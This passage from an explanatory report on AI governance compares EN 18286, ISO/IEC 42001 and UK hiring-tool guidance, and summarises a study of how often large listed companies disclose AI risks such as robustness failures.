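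An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't replace EN 18286. The European Commission says it requested a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the quality management system that the EU AI Act requires. The two standards overlap enough that a certified company may be able to reuse some of its records, but it would need to check them clause by clause.

The most useful part of ISO/IEC 42001 for a risk register is a statement of controls. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company must list every control in the standard and justify in writing including or omitting each one. This helps with missing mitigations because it makes each omission a deliberate decision. The hospital could similarly require a written reason wherever a register entry has no monitor or fallback.

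The reliability of a certificate depends on the auditors. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems. ISO/IEC 42007 is meant to help people design schemes for assessing AI systems themselves, but Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July 2026.

The United Kingdom has relied more on guidance for buyers. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *Responsible AI in Recruitment* in 2024 to help employers choose and use hiring tools. The guidance identifies ethical risks and suggests assurance mechanisms, such as evaluation metrics, risk management processes and governance practices. It gives suppliers no presumption of conformity, and employers must still obey discrimination and data protection law.

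| | EN 18286 | ISO/IEC 42001 | UK recruitment guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Provider's quality management for the AI Act | Any organisation's management of AI | Buying and using hiring tools |
| Main user | Company that provides the system | Company that develops or uses AI | Employer |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers | None under the AI Act | None of its own |
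| Evidence about one system's robustness | Indirect | Indirect | Whatever the employer asks for |

The British approach can work well when the buyer is large. A national employer can refuse to buy a tool until the supplier shows how often scores change when applicants reformat their CVs, but a shop with six staff will probably rely on the supplier's sales brochure. The EU's approach protects the shop better because the provider has to assemble the evidence whoever the customer is, but it depends more on standards that don't exist yet. A supplier that sells in both markets can use one register to answer both sets of questions.

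### What large companies disclose

Saeri, Graham and colleagues studied what the world's largest listed companies report about AI risks. They selected the 100 largest and a random 100 of the next 900, and collected 539 public documents, mostly in early 2026. They recorded which of the 24 risks in the MIT repository each company acknowledged. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised the risk as real or relevant, even if it described no response.

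Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. For the largest 1,000, the estimate is 62%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Discrimination was the risk companies acknowledged most often, at 41% of the top 100. Only 18% acknowledged "capability and robustness", the repository's category for systems that fail to perform reliably under varying conditions. The estimate for the top 1,000 is 3.6%, as only 2 of the 100 smaller companies in the sample acknowledged this risk.

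In sectors that experts had rated extremely vulnerable to robustness failures, 31% of the top 100 companies acknowledged the risk, compared with 8% in moderately vulnerable sectors. Only 6% of the top 100 mentioned overreliance and unsafe use, and 1% mentioned risks from interactions between AI agents.

These figures show that outsiders can learn very little about how companies manage robustness, but they don't show how many companies manage it. A firm may keep a detailed register without publishing it, or publish a well-written paragraph and do nothing. The researchers emailed the 178 companies for which they had contact details to ask for corrections and missing documents, but only 16 responded. The sample also leaves out unlisted developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

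Companies reported mitigations more often than the risks they are supposed to reduce. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported at least one mitigation, but they rarely gave enough detail for the researchers to match it to a risk. Version 2.0 of the Hiroshima AI Process framework, a voluntary international reporting scheme, doesn't fix this because it has no question about which mitigation addresses which risk. Saeri and colleagues want reporting frameworks to require companies to state that link.

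They cite climate reporting as a precedent. After the UK required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. Emissions can be compared in tonnes of carbon dioxide, but two companies could both report "95% robust" after testing entirely different changes. A public report on robustness would need to state at least the contributor, the test, the limit and the result. A hospital can ask for the completed row for C1 before it signs the contract, without waiting for public reports.
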